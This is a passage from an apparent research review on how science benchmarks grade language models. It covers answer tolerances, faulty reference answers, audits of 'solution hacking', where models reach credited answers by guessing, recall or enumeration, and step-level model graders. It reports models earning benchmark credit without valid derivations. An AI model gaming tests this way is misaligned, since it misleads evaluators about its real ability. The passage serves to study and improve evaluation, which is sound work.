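Much of this contrast probably comes from the tolerances at which the two tests start. QCBench's basic rule allows an error of one part in a million. A textbook that prints 34.2 may have rounded from anything between 34.15 and 34.25, so a model that correctly gives 34.23 fails until the tolerance reaches about 0.1%. The atmospheric problems start at 5%, which already allows nearly all such differences. The models on QCBench also did their arithmetic in text, where they could get the third or fourth digit wrong, while programs computed the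 atmospheric answers.

Luck accounts for some of the rise on QCBench, but probably not most of it. At the strictest setting, Grok-3 missed about 62% of the problems. If all its wrong answers were spread evenly over a factor of ten, a 20% tolerance would add about 11 points by luck, but its score rose by 30. Luck could account for all 30 only if the tolerance were around 50%. The remaining gains must come from answers that were nearly right, and the score alone can't be used to tell rounding differences from small mistakes in the chemistry.

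The same calculation suggests that wrong answers in the atmospheric test were further off. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 40% of the problems at a 5% tolerance. If its wrong answers had been spread over one factor of ten, the wider tolerance would have raised its score by more than 5 percentage points, but the score rose by 1.9. Errors of several powers of ten would explain the smaller increase, and so would the problems that ask for several quantities.

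Xie and colleagues also graded the answers with xVerify, a small language model trained to judge whether an answer matches a reference. They describe xVerify as the stricter method, but it gave several strong models higher scores than the tolerance rule did. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 38.4% to 42.7%. They attribute such gains to the models correcting themselves during verification, which can't be right if xVerify only grades answers already written, as their description implies. One of their own examples suggests that the gains came from more lenient grading. Grok-4 answered −34.2 to a question about the free energy of a protein dimer, and xVerify marked it correct although the reference was 34.2. The minus sign may reflect a different convention, or it may be a mistake about whether the dimer is forming or breaking up.

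### Correct answers that the grader rejects

Grading can also mark correct answers wrong, and in SciCode this mattered far more than accepting wrong ones. SciCode asks models to write code for research problems in physics, chemistry and other sciences, and divides each problem into steps. A program runs the model's code on test cases and compares the output with stored values. A model gets credit for a main problem only if every step passes.

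Hu and colleagues examined all 65 test problems and found 263 defects. They dropped one problem that had no definite answer and corrected the other 262 defects. Of the corrected defects, 192 made the grader reject correct solutions, and these 192 affected 58 of the remaining 64 problems. Only eight made a test too lenient.

Overly tight tolerances accounted for 13 of the 262 defects. In one, the test allowed a relative difference of 10⁻¹⁵, which is only a few times the rounding error of the computer's ordinary arithmetic. Two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can differ by more than that. Wrong reference values accounted for 33 defects. One came from a sign error in a formula for rotating coordinates, which a physicist could spot because the resulting matrix failed to preserve lengths. The largest group, 77 defects, came from conventions left out of the question,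 such as which of two equally valid signs to use.

Twelve recent models took the test before and after the corrections. Their accuracy rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on individual steps, and from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 23% of whole problems before the corrections and 92% after. Seed 2.1 Pro, which had led on whole problems, fell to sixth.

Hu and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves, so nobody outside the project has confirmed the corrections. Some corrections also give the model information that the original question didn't. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes the questions well defined without making them easier, which is clearly true when the correction specifies which of two arbitrary signs to use.

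Loosening a test to admit correct work can also let mistakes through. One SciCode problem simulates a helium atom with random numbers, and the original test required a particular random sequence. The new test accepts any average energy within 0.05 hartree (the atomic unit of energy) of the true value, −2.904. The Hartree–Fock method, a standard approximation that leaves out how the two electrons avoid each other, gives −2.862. The simulation is supposed to capture that effect, but an answer that omits it would pass because it is off by only 0.042 hartree.

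MedPhysBench also had faulty reference answers, although its maker had checked them carefully. After running the models, Nusrat read the official report on radiotherapy shielding and found that the hardest shielding problems departed from it on one rule and left one factor unspecified. Four models had scored above 99% overall, with nine wrong answers between them, and four of those nine followed the report. Two of the four were within 1.1% and 2.2% of the faulty reference. SciBench's tolerance would have marked those two correct, and Nusrat, who read the failed answers, might then have missed the defect. The other two were about 13% off and would have failed at any normal tolerance.

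SciBench's rounding may create defects of this kind. Wang and colleagues round each reference answer to three decimal places, which is harmless for 0.450 but would turn 0.0054 into 0.005. The grader would then reject the exact value as 8% too high. Storing powers of ten as part of the unit avoids this for answers written in scientific notation, but not for small numbers written as plain decimals.

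### Choosing problems that expose the shortcut

A tolerance has to be larger than the differences between correct answers and smaller than the effect of the mistakes it is meant to catch. Nusrat used the first condition to set the tolerance, then measured how well it met the second. Yang and Wang instead chose problems in which those mistakes would change the answer by more than the tolerance.

Their harder problems combine two kinds of behaviour that textbooks treat separately, such as a beam that first bends elastically and then yields. For each type of problem, they listed the textbook shortcuts a solver might use. They kept a problem only if every listed shortcut gave an error of more than 10%, ten times the basic tolerance, in at least one of the graded answers.

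A shortcut may still get some answers right. One type of problem concerns a curved strip, clamped at both ends, that suddenly snaps through when pushed in the middle. A common simplification describes the strip's shape with a single curve. In Yang and Wang's example, it gives the critical force to within 0.3% but misses the bending moment at the clamp by 68%. If the question had asked only for the force, the simplification would have passed even the 1% tolerance.

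Asking for several quantities also makes guessing harder. At a 5% tolerance, a random guess from the right factor-of-ten range has about a 4.3% chance of being accepted for one number, but only about a 0.2% chance for two unrelated numbers. Errors should also be less likely to cancel, since they would have to cancel in every quantity at once.

Other rules keep correct answers from being marked wrong. Two independent methods must agree on each reference value to one part in a million. If the wording allows more than one reading, the resulting answers must agree to within a third of the tolerance. Yang and Wang also reject problems whose answers are too sensitive to small numerical changes.

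Of the 14 models tested, those with middling scores on the harder problems mostly went wrong by taking a recognisable shortcut. A looser design might have credited those answers. However, the rule covers only shortcuts that somebody has thought of, and it tests them one at a time, so it would not exclude a pair of errors like GPT-6 Luna's.

Not every calculation can satisfy it, either. In the calibration problem above, leaving out the polarity correction changes the answer by 0.22%, while Nusrat allows 0.30% for ordinary rounding. A tolerance wide enough for the rounding therefore also accepts answers that omit the correction. The benchmark could instead ask for the correction itself, as a percentage, since a model that had left it out would have to answer zero.

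## How often is a correct answer credited without a valid derivation?

Wording cues, elimination and loose tolerances can each earn a model credit without a valid derivation. Measuring how often this happens requires reading the working behind the answers that the grader accepted. Two teams did this for hard science problems, and their results look very different. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, found shortcuts behind 8% to 44% of credited answers, depending on the model. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 154 correct answers to physics questions and found that the argument had failed in only two.

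### What Ren and colleagues count as a shortcut

Ren and colleagues use the term *solution hacking* for cases where a model reaches the correct final answer but, at an essential step, replaces the reasoning the problem was meant to test with search, enumeration, guessing or recall. To count, the working must also fail to establish the answer independently. Showing that a candidate fits some of the conditions does not establish the answer if other candidates might fit them too.

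The definition allows a model to use a method that differs from the reference solution, cite an established theorem, check a result numerically after deriving it, or work through every case if it shows that no case is missing. It also allows a model to eliminate listed options, so the audit doesn't count the most familiar multiple-choice shortcut, and its rates don't measure how many credited answers on GPQA or MMLU come from elimination. The judging rules also exempt honest mistakes, so two calculation errors that happened to cancel would not normally count.

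One physics problem asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope that has no length when unstretched. The answer is a parabola, whereas an ordinary hanging chain forms a catenary. A model got stuck on the tension, then wrote that it recalled the parabola as a "known fact" and added a two-line justification. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test the derivation. The case is fairly borderline because the derivation is short. The tension is proportional to the stretch, so the horizontal position is linear in the mass counted along the rope and the height is quadratic in it, which gives a parabola.

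The typical chemistry shortcut is to recall a compound and check it against the data. Asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass, a model recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it fits. It never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it hadn't ruled them out. In a similar problem that Ren and colleagues consider clean, the model first reduced the data to an equation linking the masses of the metal and the anion. It then tried iron and used the same equation to exclude the other candidates.

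According to the audit, about 66% of the physics shortcuts were guessed or recalled formulas, and 60% of the chemistry shortcuts were guessed answers. These shares are rough because an early version of the judge and a human expert chose the same category for only 48% of the 67 solutions that both considered shortcuts.

### Rates by difficulty and by model

Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote for competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A panel of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) judged each solution by majority vote without seeing the reference answer. No model judged its own work, so a solution by one of the three counted as a shortcut only if the other two agreed. The researchers had tuned the panel's instructions on part of a set of 300 solutions that PhD-level experts had labelled.

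They also ran the panel on 603 solutions to easier problems, from SciBench and the two lowest levels of MATH. The table shows the percentage of all solutions, right or wrong, that the panel flagged.

| Subject | Textbook | Competition | Humanity's Last Exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | 2.0% | 15.9% | 26.9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9% | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| Mathematics | 0.5% | 38.3% | 41.3% |

Some of the rise comes from the choice of models, because only strong models took the textbook problems while all eleven took the others. When Ren and colleagues kept only the strongest current version of each model family, the combined rate for all subjects still rose from 2.2% to 16.1% and then 26.3%.

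The low textbook rates are encouraging for SciBench, but they don't show that all its credited answers have valid derivations. The judging rules treat a misread table or a wrong correction factor as an honest mistake, and SciBench still credits the answer if it falls within the 5% tolerance. The panel should flag a model that drops a stated condition without saying so, as in the pendulum example, but it may not notice every case.

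The important figure for a benchmark score is the share of credited answers with a shortcut. The second column below gives this share for each model, with all subjects combined. The last two columns again cover all solutions.

| Model | Accuracy | Credited answers with a shortcut | Physics solutions with a shortcut | Chemistry solutions with a shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 11% | 31% |
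| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 5% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 12% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 6% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 7% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 21% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 31% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 43% | 66% |

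Among the nine strongest models, the share of credited answers with a shortcut ranges from 8% to 24%, with no clear trend. For example, GPT-5.2 has less than half the accuracy of GPT-5.5 but a slightly lower share. Ren and colleagues write that the share grows steeply as models get weaker, but that holds only for the two weakest models.

Weaker models take more shortcuts, but a smaller share of those shortcuts lead to the right answer. The table implies that about 46% of GPT-5.5's flagged solutions were marked correct, compared with 43% for Claude Opus 4.7, 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7% for GPT-4.1. These percentages are the audit's closest approximation to P(correct | invalid), the chance that an answer is correct when its derivation is invalid. For several strong models, they are well above the 25% expected from blind guessing on a four-option test, although many of these problems have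 no options. The percentages may be too high, because some flagged solutions were probably valid, and valid solutions are usually correct.

### Forbidding the shortcuts

If shortcuts are only a matter of style, a model told to avoid them should solve the same problems by proper derivation. Ren and colleagues tested this on the three models from the judging panel, using five prompts and, for each prompt, 1,008 solutions to competition and Humanity's Last Exam problems. One prompt was the standard one, and the other four discouraged shortcuts in different ways and told the model to say so if it could not solve the problem rigorously.

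| Prompt | Accuracy | Correct without a shortcut | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Lists forbidden shortcuts | 38.3% | 34.8% | 13.2% |
| Demands proof that the answer is necessary | 37.6% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| Explains how the solution will be graded | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Makes the model commit to a method first | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

With the three milder prompts, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points, while the share of questions answered correctly without a shortcut hardly changed. Most of the lost points had therefore come from shortcuts, which the models mostly couldn't replace with derivations. With the strictest prompt, accuracy fell by 8.2 points, from 41.5% to 33.3%, and 3.4 of those points came from solutions that the panel considered clean.

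Physics gave a different result because few shortcuts had led to correct answers. Under the standard prompt, the panel flagged 10.1% of the physics solutions but only 5.2% of the credited ones. The published percentages correspond to about 35 flagged solutions, of which five were correct. Ren and colleagues explain that many physics shortcuts consist of asserting a formula that is usually wrong. The strictest prompt therefore had few credited shortcuts to remove, and it mainly stopped the models from giving sound answers. Physics accuracy fell by 6.9 points, 5.8 of which came from the loss of clean solutions.

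In chemistry, about 11 of 68 credited answers (16%) used a shortcut. The prompt that listed forbidden shortcuts raised the share of answers that were correct without a shortcut from 31.1% to 37.2%, and overall accuracy rose slightly. The models therefore seem to have been able to solve at least some of these chemistry problems without shortcuts, although the difference is only 11 answers.

The experiment can't fully separate better reasoning from better presentation. The prompts and the judge's instructions come from the same expert labels, so the prompts revealed to the models what the judge would look for. A model could still guess an answer and then write the guess up as a derivation, though the option to decline reduces the incentive to do so.

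### 237 physics solutions, step by step

Yeadon and colleagues wanted a set of solutions with known errors for testing model graders, so they labelled each solution's final answer as correct or incorrect and separately marked the first step that contained a false claim, if there was one. Their questions came from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. They started with 228 and removed those that had images or answer options, or that needed only recall or a single step. This left 99, of which they used nine for a pilot. They dropped another 11 during labelling, mostly because the question was inconsistent or had more than one defensible answer.

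GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved the remaining 79 questions once, in numbered steps. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated the errors in all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

Of the 237 solutions, 83 had a wrong answer and 154 had a correct one. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 130 contained no error and 24 contained at least one. Yeadon and colleagues sorted these 24 by how the error related to the answer.

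- In eight, the error lay in a line of attack that the model abandoned or in a claim that it later corrected. One model said that a matrix had rank one, then calculated the rank properly a few steps later.
- In seven, the false claim concerned something the question hadn't asked. One solution misdescribed the phase of a transmitted wave, but the question was about its amplitude.
- In seven, a numerical or algebraic error didn't affect the result. One model put a wrong factor, equal to +1 or −1, into both halves of a calculation, and the two copies multiplied to 1.
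- In two, the argument supporting the answer failed.

One of these two concerned a mute on a violin bridge. The model had to determine, among other things, whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. It answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, which is the wrong quantity. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass.

The other problem was to count how many of a certain set of eigenvalues lie below 14. The model's derivation treated every non-zero eigenvalue as occurring twice and also used a wrong frequency. The two relevant eigenvalues are different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still correct. Both answers were easy to get right by luck even without listed options, because one was a choice between two directions and the other was a small whole number.

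Two failures among 154 correct answers is a rate of 1.3%. If the solutions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.2% to 4.6%, but the uncertainty is somewhat larger because each question has three solutions. Yeadon and colleagues present the two cases as illustrations, not as an estimate of how often such failures occur.

A stricter reader would also reject the seven solutions with a harmless calculation error, because a valid derivation, as defined here, needs sound steps, and a wrong factor is unsound even if it cancels. Rejecting them brings the total to 9 of 154, or 5.8%. Counting all 24 gives 15.6%, but this seems too strict, because a physicist who tries a wrong idea and then corrects it has still derived the answer.

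The labels are uncertain. The human and AI annotations agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author adjudicated the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions that reached the correct answer but contained an error. The annotators also had the reference answer, which Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge may have made them overlook subtle mistakes in solutions that reached it. GPT-5.5 both wrote a third of the solutions and helped to label them.

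### Why the two results differ

The main reason is that the audits measure different things. Ren and colleagues check whether the model did the reasoning that the problem was designed to test. Yeadon and colleagues check whether it wrote anything false, and they don't count a plausible but unsupported claim as an error. The table shows the result of applying each set of rules to four kinds of solution that reach the correct answer.

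| What the model did | Ren and colleagues | Yeadon and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalled the key formula, correctly, where it should have derived it | Shortcut | No error |
| Found the answer by a flawless numerical search where a derivation was expected | Shortcut | No error |
| Made a false claim and later corrected it | Clean | Error, but the argument holds |
| Made two honest calculation errors that cancelled | Usually clean | Error, but the result survives |

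The most common physics shortcut in the first audit would therefore often count as error-free in the second. A solution that asserts its key formula without support doesn't establish the answer, so some of the 130 solutions without errors may not be valid derivations. Ren and colleagues ran an automatic checker for faulty steps on correct answers and confirmed that the two approaches pick out different solutions. The checker passed 15% of the 109 solutions with shortcuts and found local slips in 53% of the 117 without shortcuts.

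Rates are much higher under a still broader definition that counts any logical flaw. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini to check solutions that two older open models wrote for GPQA questions. It flagged at least one flaw in 82% of the solutions in which the model settled on its answer gradually, and in 92% of those in which it settled early. The flaws included unsupported statements and minor imprecisions, and the solutions included wrong answers, so these rates don't measure the share of credited GPQA answers that lack a valid derivation.

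The rates also depend on the subject. The 8% to 44% in the first audit combines physics with mathematics and chemistry, where the panel flagged many more solutions. For physics alone, the closest comparison is between the 5.2% of credited answers in the prompt experiment (about 5 of 97) and the 1.3% found by Yeadon and colleagues (about 2 of 154). These counts are too small to show a real difference.

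There is no similar step-by-step audit of chemistry. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *oMeBench*, give an example from organic chemistry in which a model reached the correct result through implausible steps, including a redundant removal of a proton. They also scored models on writing out reaction mechanisms. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 47.6 out of 100 when both the type of each step and the intermediate molecule had to match an expert-checked reference. They do not report how often a correct product came with a wrong mechanism, but the low scores suggest that grading only the products would miss many errors in the mechanisms.

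The choice of models explains little of the difference. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the solutions in the second audit. They were also in the first, where 21.0%, 21.2% and 8.2% of their credited answers, respectively, had shortcuts. Neither audit included newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon.

Yeadon and colleagues also removed many of the questions on which a model could get credit for bad reasoning. They excluded multiple choice and were stricter about numbers than Ren and colleagues, who accept anything within 5% of the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues' rules would not automatically accept 0.18 for a reference answer of 0.175, a difference of 2.9%.

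Yeadon and colleagues judged the original reference answer wrong or unphysical for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely, and graded the retained questions against corrected answers. Ren and colleagues report that their experts noticed defects in about 3% of the problems, but the experts' task was to label solutions, not to look for defects.

The proportion of defective questions may be much higher. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists then reviewed the 98 questions on which the grader rejected every attempt. They blamed the question or its reference answer in 86 cases, the grader in four and the model in eight. The judgements were difficult, since two reviewers disagreed on 24 of the 84 questions that both read.

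A wrong reference answer can also give credit to invalid work. One of the defective questions asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither can be negative, so no valid derivation gives the reference answer of −√2, but a model that gave it would be marked correct. Another question, from a different physics benchmark, asks for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed, so a model can only guess among the three options. Ansari and colleagues reviewed only rejected answers, so they can't say how many credited answers were of this kind.

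Wrong reference answers may also have raised the rates in the first audit by causing sound solutions to be marked wrong. Suppose a grader credits 100 answers, 20 of which used shortcuts, and wrongly rejects another 40 that are sound. With correct reference answers, it would credit 140, and the share that used shortcuts would fall from 20% to about 14%.

### Are the rates for shortcuts lower bounds?

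Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds. In their comparison with expert labels, the panel missed 40 (39%) of the 103 solutions the experts considered shortcuts and wrongly flagged 32 (17%) of the 190 they considered clean. Because misses outnumbered false alarms, the panel counted fewer shortcuts than the experts did.

Whether the panel undercounts shortcuts depends on how common they are. If a share π of solutions has a shortcut, the panel misses 0.39π and wrongly flags 0.17(1 − π). It undercounts only if the first number is larger, which requires π to be above about 30%. In the expert sample, π was 35%. The table shows what the panel would report at other values of π if its error rates stayed the same.

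| True share with a shortcut | Share the panel would flag |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 39% |

For ten of the eleven models, the panel flagged less than 30% of credited answers. On these assumptions, all ten rates are too high, and the 21% for GPT-5.5 would correspond to a true share of about 9%.

These assumptions are doubtful, however, because the panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions to the textbook problems, so it can't have wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones there. The error rates also differ by subject. The published figures imply that in physics the panel missed 11 of 26 shortcuts and wrongly flagged 7 of 72 clean solutions, so it would undercount shortcuts when their true rate is above about 19% and overcount them below that. In chemistry it missed 18 of 32 and wrongly flagged 16 of 65, which raises the threshold to about 30%.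 The panel therefore probably undercounted physics shortcuts on Humanity's Last Exam, where it flagged 26.9%, and overcounted them on competition problems, where it flagged 15.9%.

The test is further complicated because the researchers oversampled solutions that an earlier, single-model auditor had flagged, so that they would have enough shortcuts to study. These made up 107 of the 300 solutions, a larger share than in the corpus as a whole. A panel is most likely to flag suspicious-looking solutions, rightly or wrongly, so on ordinary solutions its false-alarm rate is probably below 17% and its miss rate above 39%. Both differences support the claim that the panel undercounts shortcuts.

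Ren and colleagues corrected for this sampling, using the earlier auditor. In physics, experts found shortcuts in 54% of the solutions it had flagged and 17% of those it had passed. The auditor had flagged about 13% of the physics solutions by the three strongest models in the sample, so the estimated shortcut rate is 0.54 × 13% + 0.17 × 87%, or about 22%. For chemistry, they report a rise from about 21% to 38%, although the same calculation with their subject-wide error rates gives 33%. These corrected estimates are better evidence of undercounting than the panel's raw error rates. However, the physics estimate depends heavily on 12 shortcuts that experts found among 72 solutions the auditor had passed, and each solution had only one expert label.

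All 300 labelled solutions came from the three panel members, so both of the remaining judges had to agree to flag one. For the eight models outside the panel, two votes out of three were enough, which makes both correct flags and false alarms more likely. Ren and colleagues tested three votes on the labelled solutions by letting each model judge its own work, and agreement with the experts rose from 75.4% to 77.7%, but they don't report misses and false alarms separately for that version. The difference in voting rules also makes Gemini 3.1 Pro's 8.2% hard to compare with GPT-5.5's 21.0%.

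An earlier mathematics study, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), used a method better suited to estimating a lower bound. A model flagged illogical shortcuts in correct solutions, and people then reviewed the flags, confirming 14 of 17 in one set of recent problems. Human review removes most false alarms but does not find the cases the model missed, so the resulting count is more likely to be too low than too high. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% contained a shortcut again, compared with a baseline of 18.8%, so these rates depend heavily on which problems are in the set.

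None of Ren and colleagues' corrections applies specifically to credited answers, the ones that raise a benchmark score. In the physics part of the prompt experiment, the panel flagged about 5 of 97 credited answers. If it wrongly flagged clean solutions at the rate seen in the expert sample, it would have flagged about nine even if none of the 97 had a shortcut. Either its false-alarm rate is lower on correct physics solutions, or all five flags may be mistakes. If all five are real and the panel missed shortcuts at the rate seen in the expert sample, about nine of the 97 answers had a shortcut. These two cases put the share of credited answers with a shortcut between zero and about 9% for strong models on hard physics problems, before allowing for the small sample.

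## Can a grader that reads the working find the invalid steps?

Answer-only grading credits invalid working because nobody checks it. *Step-level grading* is meant to fix this. The grader splits a solution into steps, judges each one, and gives full credit only if the answer is right and the steps are sound. A grader that did this well would reject the small-angle solution to the pendulum problem.

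Physicists can grade the working, as they did for most of the solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, but their time is scarce. Benchmarks with thousands of questions therefore use language models as graders. These graders can miss invalid steps, which leaves P(correct | invalid) about as high as before, or reject sound steps, which takes marks away from valid derivations.

### With and without the reference answer

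Yeadon and colleagues used their labelled physics solutions to measure both kinds of failure. Eight models, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, read each question and its numbered solution, decided whether any step was false, and named the first false one. They did this both with and without the reference answer. When the reference answer was provided, the prompt included a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

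The main measure is *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of flawed solutions that the grader flags (*recall*) and the share of error-free solutions that it passes. A grader that flags every solution, or none, scores 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but passed only 8% of the error-free ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.525.

The table compares the average grader with a rule that ignores the working and flags a solution only if its final answer differs from the reference. The graders' recall for each group of solutions is calculated from the published averages.

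| | Graders without the answer | Graders with the answer | Rule that compares answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 | 0.888 |
| Recall, wrong final answer | about 0.65 | about 0.95 | 1 |
| Recall, right answer but flawed working | about 0.52 | about 0.44 | 0 |
| Error-free solutions passed | 0.655 | 0.757 | 1 |

Giving the graders the reference answer improved recall almost entirely on solutions with wrong answers, where it rose by 0.299. A grader can tell that something is wrong with these solutions by comparing two numbers, without checking the physics. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, recall changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030), so there is no evidence that the reference answer helped.

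The comparison rule has the highest balanced accuracy even though it finds none of the 24 solutions with invalid working behind credited answers. It flags all 83 solutions with wrong answers, for a recall of 83/107, or 0.776, and passes all 130 error-free solutions, for a specificity of 1. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 0.888. A high score on a mixed set of solutions is therefore weak evidence that a grader can find invalid working behind credited answers.

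A right answer is some evidence that the working is valid. Of the solutions with a right answer, 84% were free of errors, compared with 55% of all solutions. But this makes a grader least likely to flag errors in solutions with right answers, which are the ones a benchmark most needs it to check. When Yeadon and colleagues looked only at those solutions, balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the reference and 0.597 with it, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

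At those rates, step-level grading would do little to correct a benchmark score. The average grader without the reference would remove about 12 of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, but also about 45 of the 130 error-free ones. The share of credited solutions that contain a false step would fall only from 16% to about 12%.

Stronger graders wrongly flag far fewer sound solutions. Claude Fable 5 had the best balanced accuracy without the reference, 0.844, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the error-free solutions. The published rates imply that it caught between 7 and 12 of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers. It could therefore grade a benchmark without rejecting many sound solutions, but it would miss at least half of the flawed ones that reach the right answer.

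Many of the missed errors did not affect the result. Without the reference answer, the graders flagged about 45% of the solutions containing an error that the model later corrected or that concerned a side issue. They flagged the two solutions whose argument failed 88% of the time without the answer and 56% of the time with it. Two solutions are too few to establish either rate, but graders may catch serious failures more often than harmless slips.

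Asking graders for a verdict before showing them the reference answer did not solve the problem. Among solutions they had initially passed, they flagged 94% of those with wrong answers after seeing the reference, but only 18% of the flawed ones with right answers. They also withdrew some correct flags. A wrong reference answer misleads graders too. When Yeadon and colleagues presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the share of flawed solutions that seven of the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points.

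### Checking a colleague's worksheet

MedPhysBench, Nusrat's set of hospital physics calculations, also includes tasks in which a model checks somebody else's work. In a worksheet check, the model sees the problem and a program-written calculation in numbered steps, presented as a colleague's work. Half of the worksheets contain one planted error, and the rest are correct. In a result check, the model sees the same problem but only the colleague's final number, so it has to redo the calculation. The model never sees a reference answer.

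Most of the 12 models checked 150 correct and 150 faulty calculations in each format. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 checked half as many. The table shows the percentage of planted errors each model detected and the percentage of correct calculations it wrongly rejected.

| Model | Worksheet: detected | Worksheet: false alarms | Result only: detected | Result only: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
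| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 1% | 100% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 1% | 97% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 1% | 99% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 2% | 99% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 3% | 95% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83% | 5% | 97% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |

Gemini 4 Argon's balanced accuracy on the worksheets was above 0.99, far higher than any result in the other experiment. The worksheet task is easier because it uses standard calculations that the strongest models almost always get right themselves. The planted errors are also mostly large, with 85% of them changing the final result by at least 5%. Nusrat found that a checker could detect 37% of them, with 5% false alarms, by flagging any result outside the usual range for that type of problem.

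Seeing the working led the two gpt-oss models to raise far fewer false alarms but miss more errors. With only a result to check, a weak model compares the colleague's number with its own, which may be wrong. All 37 false alarms that gpt-oss-120b raised in result checks came with an incorrect "correction". A worksheet gives the model steps to follow, and it apparently accepts them whether or not they are right.

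False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If 1% of the calculations were wrong, at most 9% of the alarms that the seven weaker models raise in the result check would be for real errors.

All the planted errors push the final result outside the tolerance, so every faulty worksheet also has a wrong answer. MedPhysBench therefore doesn't test faulty working that leads to an accepted answer, which is the case answer-only grading misses. A physicist reading a beam calibration could notice a missing polarity correction even though leaving it out barely changes the answer, but it is unknown whether a model would.

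### A missing step

After seeing the main results, Nusrat ran a smaller test of one error, omitting the inverse-square correction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had made this error in most of its own isocentric calculations. The 20 faulty worksheets used a formula without the correction and skipped the step that computes it. Every number in them followed correctly from the formulas as written.

GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, three of the strongest models, identified the missing correction in all 20 worksheets. Three weaker models accepted most of the worksheets.

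| Model | Own calculations correct | Faulty worksheets accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | not in the summary of results | 18 of 20 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the same mistake as the colleague, and in five cases it stated that an isocentric setup needs no such correction. GPT-6 Luna's result is more worrying for step-level grading, because it usually applied the correction in its own work but still accepted worksheets without it. A grader can't find a missing step by checking each line for errors, so it has to know what a complete derivation would contain.

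Recomputing the answer isn't a safe substitute. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 20 of its own calculations right, but it accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results when it saw only the colleague's result. The test covers only one error, which Nusrat chose because models had missed it, so it doesn't show how often graders overlook omissions in general.

### Benchmarks that score the steps

Some recent physics benchmarks score the working separately from the answer. *OmniPhys* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,246 illustrated questions from Chinese schools and universities. Two model judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4, split the reference solution into key steps and count how many are correctly applied in the tested model's response. On multiple-choice and fill-in questions, many models scored much lower when credit required every key step as well as the correct answer.

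| Model | Answer score | Answer and all key steps right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.7 | 69.8% |
| GLM-4.6V | 72.1 | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.2 | 39.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.3 | 28.4% |
| Grok-4 | 46.5 | 19.0% |

The 25-point gap between GPT-5.2's answer and step scores is not the share of questions it answered correctly with invalid working. The answer score includes part marks for questions with several correct options or blanks. The step score treats a missing step like a wrong one, although the prompt told models to keep each step under about 30 words and leave out redundant explanation. But a false statement does not lower the step score if all the key steps are present, so the gap also misses some invalid working.

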